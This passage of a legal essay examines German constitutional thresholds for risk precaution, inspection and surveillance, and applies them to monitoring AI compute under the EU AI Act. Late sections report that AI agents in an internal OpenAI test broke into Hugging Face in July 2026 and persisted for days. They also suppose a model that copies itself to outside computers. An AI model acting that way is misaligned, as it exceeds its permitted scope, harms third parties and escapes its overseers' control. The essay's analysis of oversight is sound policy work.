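- Under the "state of the art", a method doesn't need general acceptance. The law keeps up better, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts.

The standard in the Atomic Energy Act is stricter than either of these. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. The Court thought that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date and so make people less safe.

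Even this standard leaves some risk. Experts estimate the chance of a reactor accident largely from past events and calculations, but they have little experience to draw on for kinds of accident that have not yet happened. The Court reasoned that demanding absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any use of technology, so estimates based on practical reason (praktische Vernunft) have to be enough. Once an accident is practically excluded by this standard, all citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty.

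The probability of an accident still has to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it must be. But the "practical reason" standard has no numerical threshold. The Court left it to the licensing authorities to decide which risks are acceptable, because they can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can.

Unlike people under surveillance, who complain that the state does too much, the farmer complained that it allowed too much. The Court's answer to him also explains why parliament may regulate without proof of harm. The state has a constitutional duty to protect life, and with nuclear power even a remote probability of harm triggers this duty. Where reasonable doubts are possible, all state bodies must try to recognise dangers in time and counter them by constitutional means. They could hardly do this if they had to wait for an accident to prove that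 the technology was dangerous.

In the 2006 profiling case, by contrast, the Court did not let a remote possibility of attack justify a search of millions of people's records. The two decisions are compatible because the first concerned the state's conditions for building a machine, whereas the second concerned police examining people.

The Court also gave parliament much of the responsibility for decisions under uncertainty. Nobody could know in 1978 whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful. The judges said there were no legal criteria for deciding this, and they would not substitute their own assessment for that of the government and parliament. But the constitution could oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision if new developments called it into question.

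Parliament did return to the question. In 1982 a Bundestag inquiry commission reported on whether the Kalkar reactor should start up, and its *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* includes a separate recommendation by a minority of the members. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never received an operating licence because the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991 for political reasons.

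### Wyhl and precaution against the unknown

The Kalkar decision left open how an authority should treat a harm that scientists can neither confirm nor rule out. The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for most disputes with public authorities, addressed this question on 19 December 1985. Its judgment concerned the first partial licence for a nuclear power station at Wyhl on the Upper Rhine, as Rülle-Hengesbach, a lawyer for opponents of another plant, notes in a court brief.

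The court held that the Atomic Energy Act requires precautions even where police law would see no danger. The authority must consider possible harms even if the only reason it cannot rule them out is that scientists don't yet know whether a certain cause has a certain effect. It must take account of theoretical considerations and calculations as well as practical engineering experience. To allow for gaps in knowledge, it must make sufficiently conservative assumptions.

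In police law, a lack of knowledge usually counts against the state, as with a suspected danger, but after Wyhl it can be a reason to require further precautions at a reactor. The operator needs a licence before starting, and the authority may not grant one while it has relevant doubts about the precautions. The operator therefore bears much of the burden of uncertainty.

The opponents of Wyhl still lost the case, although the power station was never built. The court held that the executive is responsible for investigating and assessing risks, and that judges may not replace its view of a scientific dispute with their own. They mainly check whether the authority investigated thoroughly enough and made tenable assumptions. The judgment set a strict standard for precaution but gave the authorities considerable freedom in applying it.

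### The Genetic Engineering Act and disputed science

In 2010, by contrast, the state government of Saxony-Anhalt argued that the federal rules on genetically modified crops were too strict. Farmers who grew these crops had to take precautions against their spread, report their fields to a federal register and, even if they had followed good practice, compensate neighbours for contaminated harvests.

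The government's main argument against the duty of precaution was that a crop reaches the market only after an authority has examined and approved it, so an approved crop is not dangerous and needs no further precautions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) rejected this because an approval is a forecast and cannot exclude unforeseen harm. The judges acknowledged that the duty lets authorities intervene earlier than police law would, but accepted this because the science was uncertain. They gave parliament broad discretion in a field where scientists and the public were both divided.

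According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), people can hardly reverse the effects of genetic engineering or stop modified material from spreading once it is in the environment. As long as the long-term consequences remain unclear, parliament has a particular duty of care as well as the freedom to be cautious. This duty includes protecting natural resources for future generations.

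The Court also let parliament assume a "basic risk" (Basisrisiko) in genetically modified organisms. According to Bickenbach's *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*, this means that parliament doesn't need empirical proof that these organisms are hazardous while the science is unsettled. Bickenbach criticises the decision for upholding massive intrusions on academic freedom, and thinks the Court tends to regard risky conduct as undesirable and therefore less worthy of protection. The assumption was controversial enough that the association InnoPlanta commissioned a legal study of the case, in which Kluth (2012) examined it.

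Bickenbach's criticism is strongest for research. Scientists reduce uncertainty by doing experiments, so rules that discourage experiments may prolong the ignorance that justifies the rules. The Court considered the value of research, including research into the risks, but noted that an organism not yet approved may be especially risky because scientists may not know how it works or what harm it can do. It was satisfied that the law still allowed field trials, with less containment at each step if the previous step had proved safe.

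Parliament's discretion is limited because every duty must still be proportionate. The Federal Constitutional Court stressed that growing approved crops remained lawful. The authorities could not demand absolute certainty that nothing would spread, since this would amount to a ban. Farmers had to avoid the spread as far as possible and otherwise minimise it.

### Licences, registers and records

Technical safety law mostly relies on a few tools that don't require a suspect. The strongest is the licence. The activity is forbidden until an authority has checked it, and the operator has to provide the information for this check. A notification duty is milder because the operator doesn't need individual permission but has to tell the authority before starting. Some laws also require operators to keep records and produce them on request. For example, the Genetic Engineering Act requires laboratories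 to document their work. Inspectors also visit to check whether the records match what is happening on site.

The register of genetically modified crops shows what the constitution requires of a notification duty. Farmers had to report their name and address, the crop, its modified traits and the field at least three months before sowing. Anyone could look up the crop and the field online. To obtain a farmer's name, a person had to show a legitimate interest, and the authority had to check whether the farmer's interest in secrecy outweighed it. The authority deleted the data after 15 years.

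Saxony-Anhalt objected that the register would help opponents of genetic engineering find and destroy the fields. The Court considered the register a serious intrusion on informational self-determination, partly because anyone could copy the online data and use them for any purpose, including planning a crime. It still upheld the register and did not require a danger or a suspicion against any farmer. It reasoned that the farmers had given cause for the reporting duty by doing something that could considerably affect the environment and other people. The information concerned only their work, and reporting it took little effort. Opponents had attacked fields before the register existed, and the Court saw vandalism as a matter for the police and the criminal courts.

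This reasoning applies only to people who have chosen the regulated activity, not to everyone connected with a hazardous technology. It covers a farmer who sows a modified crop, but a register of customers who buy bread made from that crop would need a different justification.

### Why an inspector may enter without a danger

An inspector may enter a workshop without suspecting anything, although the police need at least an identifiable danger to tap its owner's telephone. The inspector's power is hard to explain from the constitution's text, because the Court counts business premises as part of the "home" that Article 13 protects. Article 13(7) allows interference with the home, other than searches and technical surveillance, only against certain serious dangers. Applied literally to every workshop and factory, this rule would make routine inspections almost impossible.

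The Court solved this problem in a 1971 decision on craft businesses by holding that ordinary inspections of business premises are not "interferences and restrictions" within the meaning of Article 13(7). As BVerfG (2007) restates the decision, this is true only under certain conditions:

- A specific statute must authorise the entry.
- The entry must serve a permitted purpose and be necessary for it.
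- The statute must make clear the purpose of the visit and what the inspectors may examine, and how far they may go.
- Inspectors may come only when the premises are normally open for business.

The legal construction is somewhat artificial, since an inspector's visit is an interference in any ordinary sense. But there are good reasons to treat it differently from a secret telephone tap. The owner knows about the visit and can object to it. Business premises are also more open to the outside world than a flat, since customers, suppliers and employees come and go, and the owner has chosen to use the rooms for this purpose.

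Safety inspections also differ from telephone surveillance in that their limited purpose restricts what the inspector learns. An inspector who checks the valves on a chlorine tank learns about the valves, whereas nobody can know in advance what a telephone conversation will contain.

The operator has also chosen an activity that can harm others. The Court applied the same reasoning to random checks of drivers and businesses in its ruling on number plates. Somebody who earns money from storing chlorine can be expected to show that the tank is safe. That choice justifies questions about the tank, but inspectors would need another reason to read the operator's private letters.

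These reasons are convincing together, but each is weaker alone. Secretly copying a company's safety records would affect only its business, but the company could not defend itself. A visit to a tradesman who keeps his tools in his family's garage may be open and brief, but it still intrudes on his private life.

### Surveillance under another name

The 2007 case involved such a garage. A journeyman painter near Würzburg had a permit to work as an itinerant tradesman, but not the qualifications for an ordinary painting business. In October 2003 a representative of the local chamber of crafts came for a "business visit" and found nobody in. The chamber announced another visit and told the painter it suspected him of running an unregistered business, but he refused to let its representatives in. The chamber then asked the authorities to open proceedings against him, and he sued.

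The chamber relied on its right to inspect businesses for the official register of crafts. It argued that a visit was the least intrusive way to find out what he was doing, since the alternatives were to watch him, question his customers or arrange sham orders. The national association of crafts added that chambers made fewer than 60 formal inspections a year nationwide, and only when they had concrete grounds.

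The painter lost in two Bavarian courts but won in Karlsruhe. The chamber already knew that he could not be registered, so it had nothing left to check for the register. The visit could only have served to collect evidence against him. Looking for something that the occupant doesn't want to reveal is a search, and a search generally needs a judge's order. The chamber's defenders had presented its concrete grounds as a sign of restraint, but these grounds counted against it, because an authority that suspects a particular person of an offence has to use the procedure for suspects.

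That procedure is much stricter. In another craft case, the BVerfG overturned orders to search a man's home and business because a single job was not enough to suspect him of illegal work on a considerable scale. If an authority could call its search an inspection, it would avoid this test.

The painter's victory shows that courts can enforce the distinction, but they may also fail to do so for decades. The BVerfG noted that courts and scholars had traditionally read the chamber's powers more widely, and cited decisions going back to 1956. It took the case partly because this pointed to a general neglect of fundamental rights. The painter had to spend more than three years in court over one visit, which few tradesmen would do.

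Inspection can also turn into surveillance without any change in its official purpose. Suppose a regulator replaces a yearly visit to a chemical plant with a permanent video feed from the control room. The feed is not secret and its purpose is safety, but it also records when each employee arrives, whom they talk to and how often they take a break. The regulator would need a separate justification for such detailed records, because the employees, unlike the operator, did not choose to run a hazardous plant.

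Finally, other authorities may want the data that a regulator has collected. The files that the BKA used in the search for sleepers, for example, included details that pilots had provided in order to fly. A regulator may be able to collect data without a concrete danger, but the police need one to compare it with other files in a search like this.

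## What monitoring AI compute would collect and whose rights it affects

Some researchers want governments to supervise advanced AI through its hardware, much as regulators supervise nuclear technology through uranium. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the most capable models need a great deal of computing power, and that officials can count and track chips but can hardly measure engineers' skill. The comparison with uranium has limits, because chips have far more everyday uses, and once a developer publishes a model, people can run copies on their own machines. Supervision would aim to prevent large-scale harm from the most advanced models, a danger that EU law calls systemic risk. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons.

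### Five ways of monitoring compute

Suppose three users share a data centre near Frankfurt. A company is training a large model on 10,000 chips, and a hospital rents eight chips to analyse X-rays. A student is asking a chatbot about her depression, and the chatbot runs on other chips there.

The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Measure | Data it yields | Whom the data concern |
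|---|---|---|
| Notification of large training runs | The developer, the model and the amount of computation | The company training the model |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, addresses, payment details, perhaps a firm's owners | Everyone who rents chips above a set amount, possibly including the hospital |
| Reports of chip locations | Serial numbers, owners, sites and sales | Whoever owns or operates the chips |
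| Automated classification of workloads | Chip use, electricity use or network traffic, and a conclusion about what the chips are doing | Cloud customers and, if it uses network traffic, the people who use their services |
| Inspection of code, model weights or prompts | How a model works, or what people have asked it | The developer and, if inspectors read prompts, the student |

The order isn't strict. A report that a company keeps 5,000 chips in Frankfurt reveals less about any person than a copy of a freelancer's passport does. Location reporting is more intrusive if the chips transmit their position continuously or are in somebody's home.

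Several of these proposals depend on cloud companies, which rent out chips and so already deal with the customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) considers how these companies could act as intermediaries for regulators, and discusses record keeping, identity verification, workload classification and compute accounting (adding up how much computation a customer has used).

Billing records alone can distinguish some customers. In a 30-day month, the company in the example uses 7.2 million chip-hours and the hospital uses 5,760, figures the cloud company already needs for billing. But these records may not show whether a big customer is training a new model or running a finished one for millions of users.

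### Telling what the chips are doing

Electricity use could help with this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines what a verifier could infer from a single meter. Training repeats the same kind of step many times, which can give its power use a regular rhythm. The study models the load behind the meter as a sum:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(t) = P^{\text{main}}(t) + \sum_{j} P_j^{\text{tr}}(t) + \sum_{k} P_k^{\text{ft}}(t)$$

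The first term is the power that the main training run draws at time *t*. The other two are the total power drawn by the smaller training runs and by the fine-tuning runs, in which developers train an existing model further. For comparison, the study replaces the main run with inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Inference gets the same share of peak power but draws less on average. The smaller training runs make the search harder because their rhythms are in the same range as the main run's.

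A meter for the whole building reveals almost nothing about individuals. It can't show what the student wrote, or even that she used the chatbot.

Network traffic could provide much more detailed evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device", which would capture and process a cluster's traffic so that parties who distrust each other could check it later. The device would supply only raw evidence of how the chips were used, so somebody would still have to work out whether that use complied with the rules. It also could not find undeclared chips.

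If such a device recorded the whole building's traffic, it would also handle the student's messages. Storing only short digital fingerprints would reveal less than storing copies. But the Federal Constitutional Court's 2018 number-plate ruling suggests that checking her messages would still affect her rights, even if the device deleted them immediately.

Other techniques limit what an inspector learns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing, a hardware feature that can let several parties share information only for specific purposes. For example, an authority might run an agreed test on a model and receive the result without seeing the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in pilot safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software,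 but existing versions are probably still limited.

Protecting the chips against tampering can also affect people who have nothing to do with the model. One option in the same study is to watch servers with tamper-evident video cameras, which could record the technicians who work there.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which applies directly in Germany, already contains a version of the mildest measure. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.

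If each of the company's 10,000 chips carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training run passes this threshold after about 29 days. At the same speed per chip, the hospital's eight chips would take about 99 years to reach it.

The total includes computation for initial training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. *Recital 111* of the Act says that computation is only an approximation of what a model can do, and that the threshold should change as technology improves.

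*Article 52*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so the duty can apply before training ends. The company must supply the information that shows the condition is met, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models itself, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

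Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold because tens of models would probably pass it within months. As models of that size become more common, size alone becomes weaker evidence of danger, so burdens on fundamental rights that depend on it become harder to justify.

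The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the figure unchanged. According to the law firm Cooley, it postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibited practices. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the regulation made the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, solely responsible for overseeing AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

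Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps these powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

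The Act also allows a form of the most intrusive measure, though only for models. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained aren't enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission must give the purpose and reasons when it requests access, but there doesn't have to be a danger in the sense of German police law.

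Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it may equal the access that the provider's own employees have. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and outside experts must keep business secrets confidential. The regulation does not list access to users' prompts, but an inspector with access to the hosting infrastructure might come across them.

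### Germany's implementing act

Germany's own act took effect on 29 July 2026. It made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisory authority for AI systems (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). Other authorities remain responsible for their own fields, as the financial regulator is for AI in banking.

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) applies to AI systems, such as software used to select job applicants, and leaves general-purpose models to the Commission. § 11 gives the authorities the inspection powers of EU product-safety law. Inspectors may enter business premises during normal hours, and at other times only to prevent acute dangers to public safety and order. They can carry out some checks remotely. Under § 9, the authorities involved may exchange personal data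 and business secrets if strictly necessary for their tasks under the German act or the EU AI Act, but this does not give the police general access to the files.

Neither the AI Act nor the German act requires cloud companies to check every large customer's identity, report where their chips are or classify workloads. Those measures would need new legislation.

### A company's model and a person's prompts

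The same measure can affect the company, the hospital and the student in different ways. Besides the rights usually at issue in surveillance cases, the company can invoke occupational freedom under Article 12 of the Basic Law, which protects business secrets. The table shows which rights each measure would mainly affect if the Basic Law applied.

| Measure | Companies | Private individuals |
|---|---|---|
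| Notification of training runs | Business secrets | Hardly any, except for named contacts |
| Identity checks | A weaker form of informational self-determination | Informational self-determination |
| Chip locations | Business secrets | Informational self-determination, if the chips belong to an individual |
| Classification from billing or electricity data | Business secrets | Informational self-determination, if the data relate to an individual customer |
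| Classification from network traffic | Secrecy of telecommunications; business secrets | Secrecy of telecommunications |
| Inspection of code and weights | Business secrets; protection of business premises if inspectors enter | Informational self-determination, if personal data can be extracted from the model |
| Inspection of prompts | Business secrets; secrecy of telecommunications in transit | Secrecy of telecommunications in transit; other privacy rights after storage |

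Traffic between two chips working on the same calculation is not obviously communication between people, so the secrecy of telecommunications may not cover it. The case for protecting the student's message to the chatbot is much stronger while the message is in transit. A device that captured everything entering and leaving the cluster would have to separate chip traffic from such messages before anyone could say that it affected only machines.

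It is less clear which right protects her message once the company that runs the chatbot has stored it. That company is arguably the recipient, so the secrecy of telecommunications would no longer apply, but informational self-determination still would. If an authority secretly broke into the server, the right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems could also apply, because the 2016 BKA judgment extended it to personal data that people entrust to external servers. A conversation about depression can also belong to the core of private life.

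Model weights are mainly a business secret, but a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. Similarly, an inspector who opened the hospital's files to see what its eight chips were doing would find X-rays of patients who may never have heard of the cloud company.

The training company chose to run a very large model and can object when an authority asks about it. The student and the patients did not choose the regulated activity and would not normally know about an inspection. Inspectors can reduce the effect on them by examining only the training company's account and machines.

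### EU rights and German rights

The Basic Law does not govern all of this monitoring. In two decisions of 6 November 2019 on the right to be forgotten online, the Federal Constitutional Court explained which fundamental rights it applies. If EU law fully harmonises a matter, leaving member states no room for their own rules, the Court reviews German authorities' acts under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If EU law leaves them room, the Court primarily applies the Basic Law.

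The Charter protects similar interests. Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter also requires limits on these rights to be proportionate, but it does not contain the German scale of concrete and identifiable dangers. If the Commission demanded the company's model weights, the company would have to bring any challenge in the EU courts, which would apply the Charter.

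The inspection powers in the German implementing act come mostly from EU regulations, but the Bundestag set limits on when inspectors may enter business premises and expressly restricted Article 13 of the Basic Law. It evidently thought that German fundamental rights applied to those limits.

Police and intelligence powers remain under the Basic Law. The German thresholds would apply if the BKA wanted to read a suspect's prompts, or if a domestic intelligence service wanted to know who had rented 10,000 chips. EU law can still limit what Germany requires companies to do to help the authorities. For example, the Court of Justice ruled against general storage of traffic data to fight crime.

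The AI Act may also limit new German legislation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. A German law that required a second notification of the same training runs could therefore conflict with EU law. A law on chip locations or cloud customers would overlap less with the Act.

Data collected under one system of rights can also come under the other. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur might find a message about a planned bombing while checking an AI system under EU rules. Even if the Charter governed the inspection, the police would need a basis in German law to obtain the message and use it against its author, and that law would have to comply with the Basic Law.

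## Which compute measures the thresholds would allow

No German court seems to have ruled on monitoring AI compute, so the outcomes suggested here are inferred from rulings on telephones, number plates, databases and reactors. Hardly any scholarship seems to treat an AI system as a danger in the sense of police law. The closest substantial work is about compensation. Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023) compares liability for people, animals and technical systems that act on their own, and treats the risks of such autonomy as generally uncontrollable and typically hard to estimate. *KI vor Gericht*, a 2019 presentation by the IT-Planungsrat on the state's own use of AI, describes administrative law as better prepared for AI than one might expect, but leaves decisions on residual risk and attribution to parliament.

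The table applies the criteria from the case law to five measures.

| Measure | Intrusion | Protected interest | Facts about the case | People affected | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs | Slight and open | Life, public safety | None | Developers who choose such runs | Allowed |
| Cloud companies keep customers' identities | Moderate | Depends on the later request | None for storage, a danger for police access | All customers above a set size | Allowed with safeguards |
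| Software classifies all workloads | Moderate to severe | At least considerable weight | None | All customers, perhaps their users | Only in a narrow form |
| Police secretly search a group's servers | Very severe | Life | A planned attack, a period, known people | The group, perhaps strangers | Allowed |
| Police secretly search a laboratory | Very severe | Many lives | An expert estimate | The laboratory and its staff | Not allowed |

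### Reporting large training runs

If a duty to report large training runs counts as risk precaution, a statute could impose it without any facts that point to a danger. Every developer would have to give a regulator its name, the model and the size of the run before starting a training run above a set amount of computation. The Federal Constitutional Court let parliament assume a basic risk in genetically modified crops while the science was unsettled, and parliament could make the same assumption about very large models. The AI Act already contains a similar duty.

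The best objection is that training a model harms nobody. Modified maize can spread its pollen as soon as it flowers, whereas a model stays on its servers until somebody uses it, so parliament could wait and regulate only the use. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, weakens this objection. The agents that attacked it were part of an internal OpenAI test, and some ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, so a regulator that first learns of a model when it goes on sale may be too late to prevent harm.

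The reporting duty depends on a sensible threshold. A student with one graphics card has not chosen an especially hazardous activity, so the comparison with the farmers would fail if she had to report.

### Keeping customers' identities

Suppose cloud companies had to check who rents more than 100 chips and keep the names for a year in case the police need them. The Court's existing rules on telephone subscriber data would apply to police requests for a name, and its rules on data retention would apply to the storage. The measure can therefore be lawful if the data are secure and the police can obtain them only when there is a danger.

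The police could not build their own register of chip renters by keeping the answers to old requests. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), an authority must in principle delete personal data once it has closed the case for which it collected them, because the data have then served their purpose.

The Court's 2010 warning that telephone data retention was no model for storing everything else is an argument against identity checks. Identity checks also look worse than telephone retention in one respect, because telephone companies already produced most of the data they had to keep, while a cloud company that accepts prepaid customers would have to create a new record. The objection probably fails as long as the record contains little information and the minimum size for a check excludes most people. A hospital's entry would show that it rented 120 chips,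 but nothing about its patients. If the duty began with the first chip-hour, the records would come close to a register of everyone who does serious computing, and the 2010 warning would carry much more weight.

The access rule also has a drawback. If an unknown shell company rents 10,000 chips, that alone is not a danger, so the police may not ask who owns it. A regulator that enforces the reporting duty could ask, because it would only be checking whether somebody should have reported a training run. But it could not pass the name to the police just because they wanted it.

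### Classifying every workload

Continuous classification is harder to justify because it starts by searching every customer. Software in each data centre would estimate what each customer's chips were doing and report any undeclared training run. Under the 2018 number-plate ruling, such a check needs a specific reason unless the people checked control a special source of danger. That exception may cover a developer with 10,000 chips, but it does not cover a hospital with eight.

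Whether a measure would be allowed depends largely on what data the software reads. Billing and electricity data show roughly how much a customer computes. Network traffic can contain other people's messages, and a statute that had software read all of it would resemble the order to search 40 million customers' internet queries, which the Federal Constitutional Court suspended in 2025. The Court also derives a ban on sweeping surveillance from human dignity, which requires the authorities to consider the combined effect of several measures on the same person. Using software to classify a freelancer's computing might be acceptable on its own, but not if the police are also tapping her telephone and tracking her car.

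Errors are a further problem, and some invented numbers show how large it could be. Suppose there are 100,000 cloud customers, of whom four are hiding a large training run. The software finds all four but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, which is about 1,000 customers. The chance that a flagged customer is hiding something is then

$$\frac{4}{4 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.4\%$$

No judge should accept such a flag as a specific fact about anyone. But a hidden run of this size needs many chips, so the software could check only the 200 largest customers. It would then wrongly flag about two of them, and the chance that a flag is correct would rise to about two in three. Checking fewer customers would also make the measure less intrusive.

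The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that scanning number plates is acceptable because no person ever sees anything about the drivers whom the software clears. Supporters of the broad version could make the same argument about computing customers, but it is hard to see why it should succeed there. The narrow version has a reasonable chance. It would use only billing or electricity data from very large customers and send the results to a regulator, which would first ask the customer for an explanation. If the police wanted to link the results with their own files to find unknown suspects, they would probably need at least an identifiable danger, as the Court required for similar analysis of the counter-terrorism database. An intelligence service would need a specific activity or group to investigate.

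### Secretly searching a group's servers

Suppose three people have rented 40 chips in Frankfurt. An informant reports that they are training a model to break into the control systems of waterworks, and that they want to poison a city's water in October to force the release of a prisoner. The police know the type of event, the period and the people, so the facts satisfy the event route. The three are also responsible for the danger, which is a requirement for secretly searching the servers. The police could therefore carry out this search with a judge's order, although it is one of the deepest intrusions German law allows.

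The strongest objection is that spyware could expose the private messages of people who have nothing to do with the threat. If the group pays for its chips by running a chatbot, for example, spyware could capture what 20,000 users write about their work, illnesses and marriages. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised in 2016 that spyware offers a choice between "full access or no access at all", so it relies heavily on an independent body to screen the data after collection and remove intimate material before the police see it. The police must still use any available technical means to isolate such material in advance.

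In this example, the training code and chat records can probably be separated, because they are normally stored in different places. If they couldn't be, the search would mainly affect people who had nothing to do with the waterworks. That would make it much harder to defend, because under the event route the police must confine a measure largely to those involved. An attack on a city's water might still justify a brief and tightly supervised search.

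Whether a search is allowed also depends on which police force wants to carry it out. The BKA's powers cover international terrorism, so if the three were ordinary blackmailers, the case would normally belong to a state force. Bavaria's statute allows secret computer searches when there is an impending danger, but the courts have yet to decide whether that power, among others, is constitutional.

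### Secretly searching a laboratory

The last measure is spyware, which the police want to install on the servers of a laboratory that plans to train a new model next spring. They base this on a survey in which experts estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause a catastrophe with ten million deaths.

The police lack facts, although the interest at stake is as weighty as any and they know exactly whom they want to watch. The experts rely on general knowledge about models of this kind. They cannot say when the "catastrophe" would happen, or whether it would be a pandemic, a collapse of the power grid or something nobody has thought of. The 2016 judgment rules out deep surveillance on such a basis. VerfGH München likewise held that a vague suspicion and a bare possibility of harm are not enough even for Article 11a, which permits only milder measures. HföD's *Abgrenzungen zu Gefahrbegriffen*,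 a teaching paper from Bavaria's college for public servants, explains that in an "individual case" the course of events has already begun, so officers can largely say who, where, when and how. The model here does not exist yet, so nobody can give those details.

The argument for the search is serious. A 1-in-1,000 chance of ten million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, more than from almost any bomb plot. The estimate is for this particular model, not an industry average. In the Kalkar decision, the Court also said that even a remote probability of a nuclear accident triggers the state's duty to protect life.

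The Kalkar decision was about licensing a reactor, so the stricter 2006 profiling decision is a better guide for searches of people's data. The necessity test alone would probably rule out secretly searching a laboratory's computers with spyware. Unlike most suspects, a laboratory has an address, managers and a reason to cooperate, so an inspector can ask to see the model. If inspection works about as well as spyware, the spyware isn't necessary. The police would have a stronger case if the laboratory had lied to inspectors or started deleting files.

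Facts about the model would change the case more than a higher estimate would. Suppose the laboratory's tests show that the model copies itself to outside computers whenever it can, and the staff intend to connect it to the internet on Monday. This could well be a concrete danger. The police could then order the laboratory not to connect the model, and they would have no reason to keep the order secret.

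### Harm that nobody intends

The thresholds fit AI worst in this case, because nobody in that laboratory wants to hurt anyone. The conduct route requires a person who will probably commit a terrorist crime, so it cannot apply to a developer who hopes the model will be safe.

Whether the event route covers an accident is more of an open question. The Federal Constitutional Court requires facts that indicate the involvement of specific persons, and an engineer who is about to connect a faulty model is involved in the ordinary sense of the word. But the Court introduced the lower threshold for measures to prevent crimes. It has since accepted an identifiable danger in other fields, but apparently never for an accident.

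Article 11a gives the Bavarian police little scope to act against risk from AI compute. An engineer's failure to isolate a model is a human omission, but it is not an "attack" as VerfGH München understands the word, because it is neither active nor aimed at harm. An attack by software is arguably an attack by the person who started it, as with a time bomb, if that person meant the software to do damage. The argument is not convincing if the software was only meant to take a test.

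The police may therefore act earlier against a person who intends harm than against a machine that could do much greater harm by accident. They have to wait for a concrete danger before acting against the machine. Storms and animals can create such a danger, so presumably software can too. A decent reason for treating intention differently is that it makes harm easier to predict. A bomber who finds one station guarded will look for another, whereas a cracked wall can't adapt. But this is a weaker reason for treating AI agents differently from people if the agents keep trying new methods when one fails, as those in the July 2026 incident did for days.

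### Who answers for an AI system

When a system poses a concrete danger, the police need someone they can order to act. One possible basis for the order is that person's control of a dangerous thing. Police law treats animals as things, as a teaching text from the Universität Heidelberg notes, and a dog is an attractive analogy for such a system because it acts on its own and may bite without its owner wanting it to. Police law is stricter here than private law because it does not require fault. Mayrhofer's comparison shows that, under private law, the user of an autonomous system is generally liable for damages only if at fault.

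The comparison is imperfect because German civil law recognises only physical objects as things, and a model is a set of numbers. The police could instead rely on control of the servers, since whoever runs them can switch them off. But the thing must also cause the danger directly, and a court could rule either way on whether a server does. A defence lawyer would argue that a server is no more dangerous than a telephone used to make a threat.

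The operator's conduct is a firmer basis. Ennuschat explains that the decisive link in the causal chain is usually, but not always, the last. In the classic exception, a shopkeeper's window display draws a crowd that blocks the pavement, forcing other people to walk in a busy road. The onlookers are the last link, but the shopkeeper may also be responsible. AI agents are not people, so the last human link is normally whoever launched them. The exception would matter more for a developer who published a model that somebody else is running.

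The police can often choose between several parties when ordering someone to end a danger. Suppose agents on rented chips in Frankfurt are breaking into a hospital's network. The customer who launched them lives abroad and doesn't answer the phone, but the cloud company can cut the power within a minute. Durner's *Richtung polizeilicher Maßnahmen* explains that the choice depends on what will end the danger effectively. It adds that, as a rough rule, the person whose conduct caused the danger comes before the person who controls its source only if acting against either would be equally effective. The police should therefore turn to the cloud company. An earlier permit would seldom protect the company, since according to Durner a permit protects its holder only for what the authority actually examined.

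The teaching materials disagree about who counts as responsible if six customers share the machines and the police don't know whose agents are causing the danger. According to the Heidelberg text, a person whom the police merely suspect of causing an existing danger counts as non-responsible. Durner treats such a person as responsible if the danger is real. The disagreement would matter little during an attack on a hospital, because the police may then impose measures on uninvolved people anyway. With a slower danger, it could determine whether the police may act.

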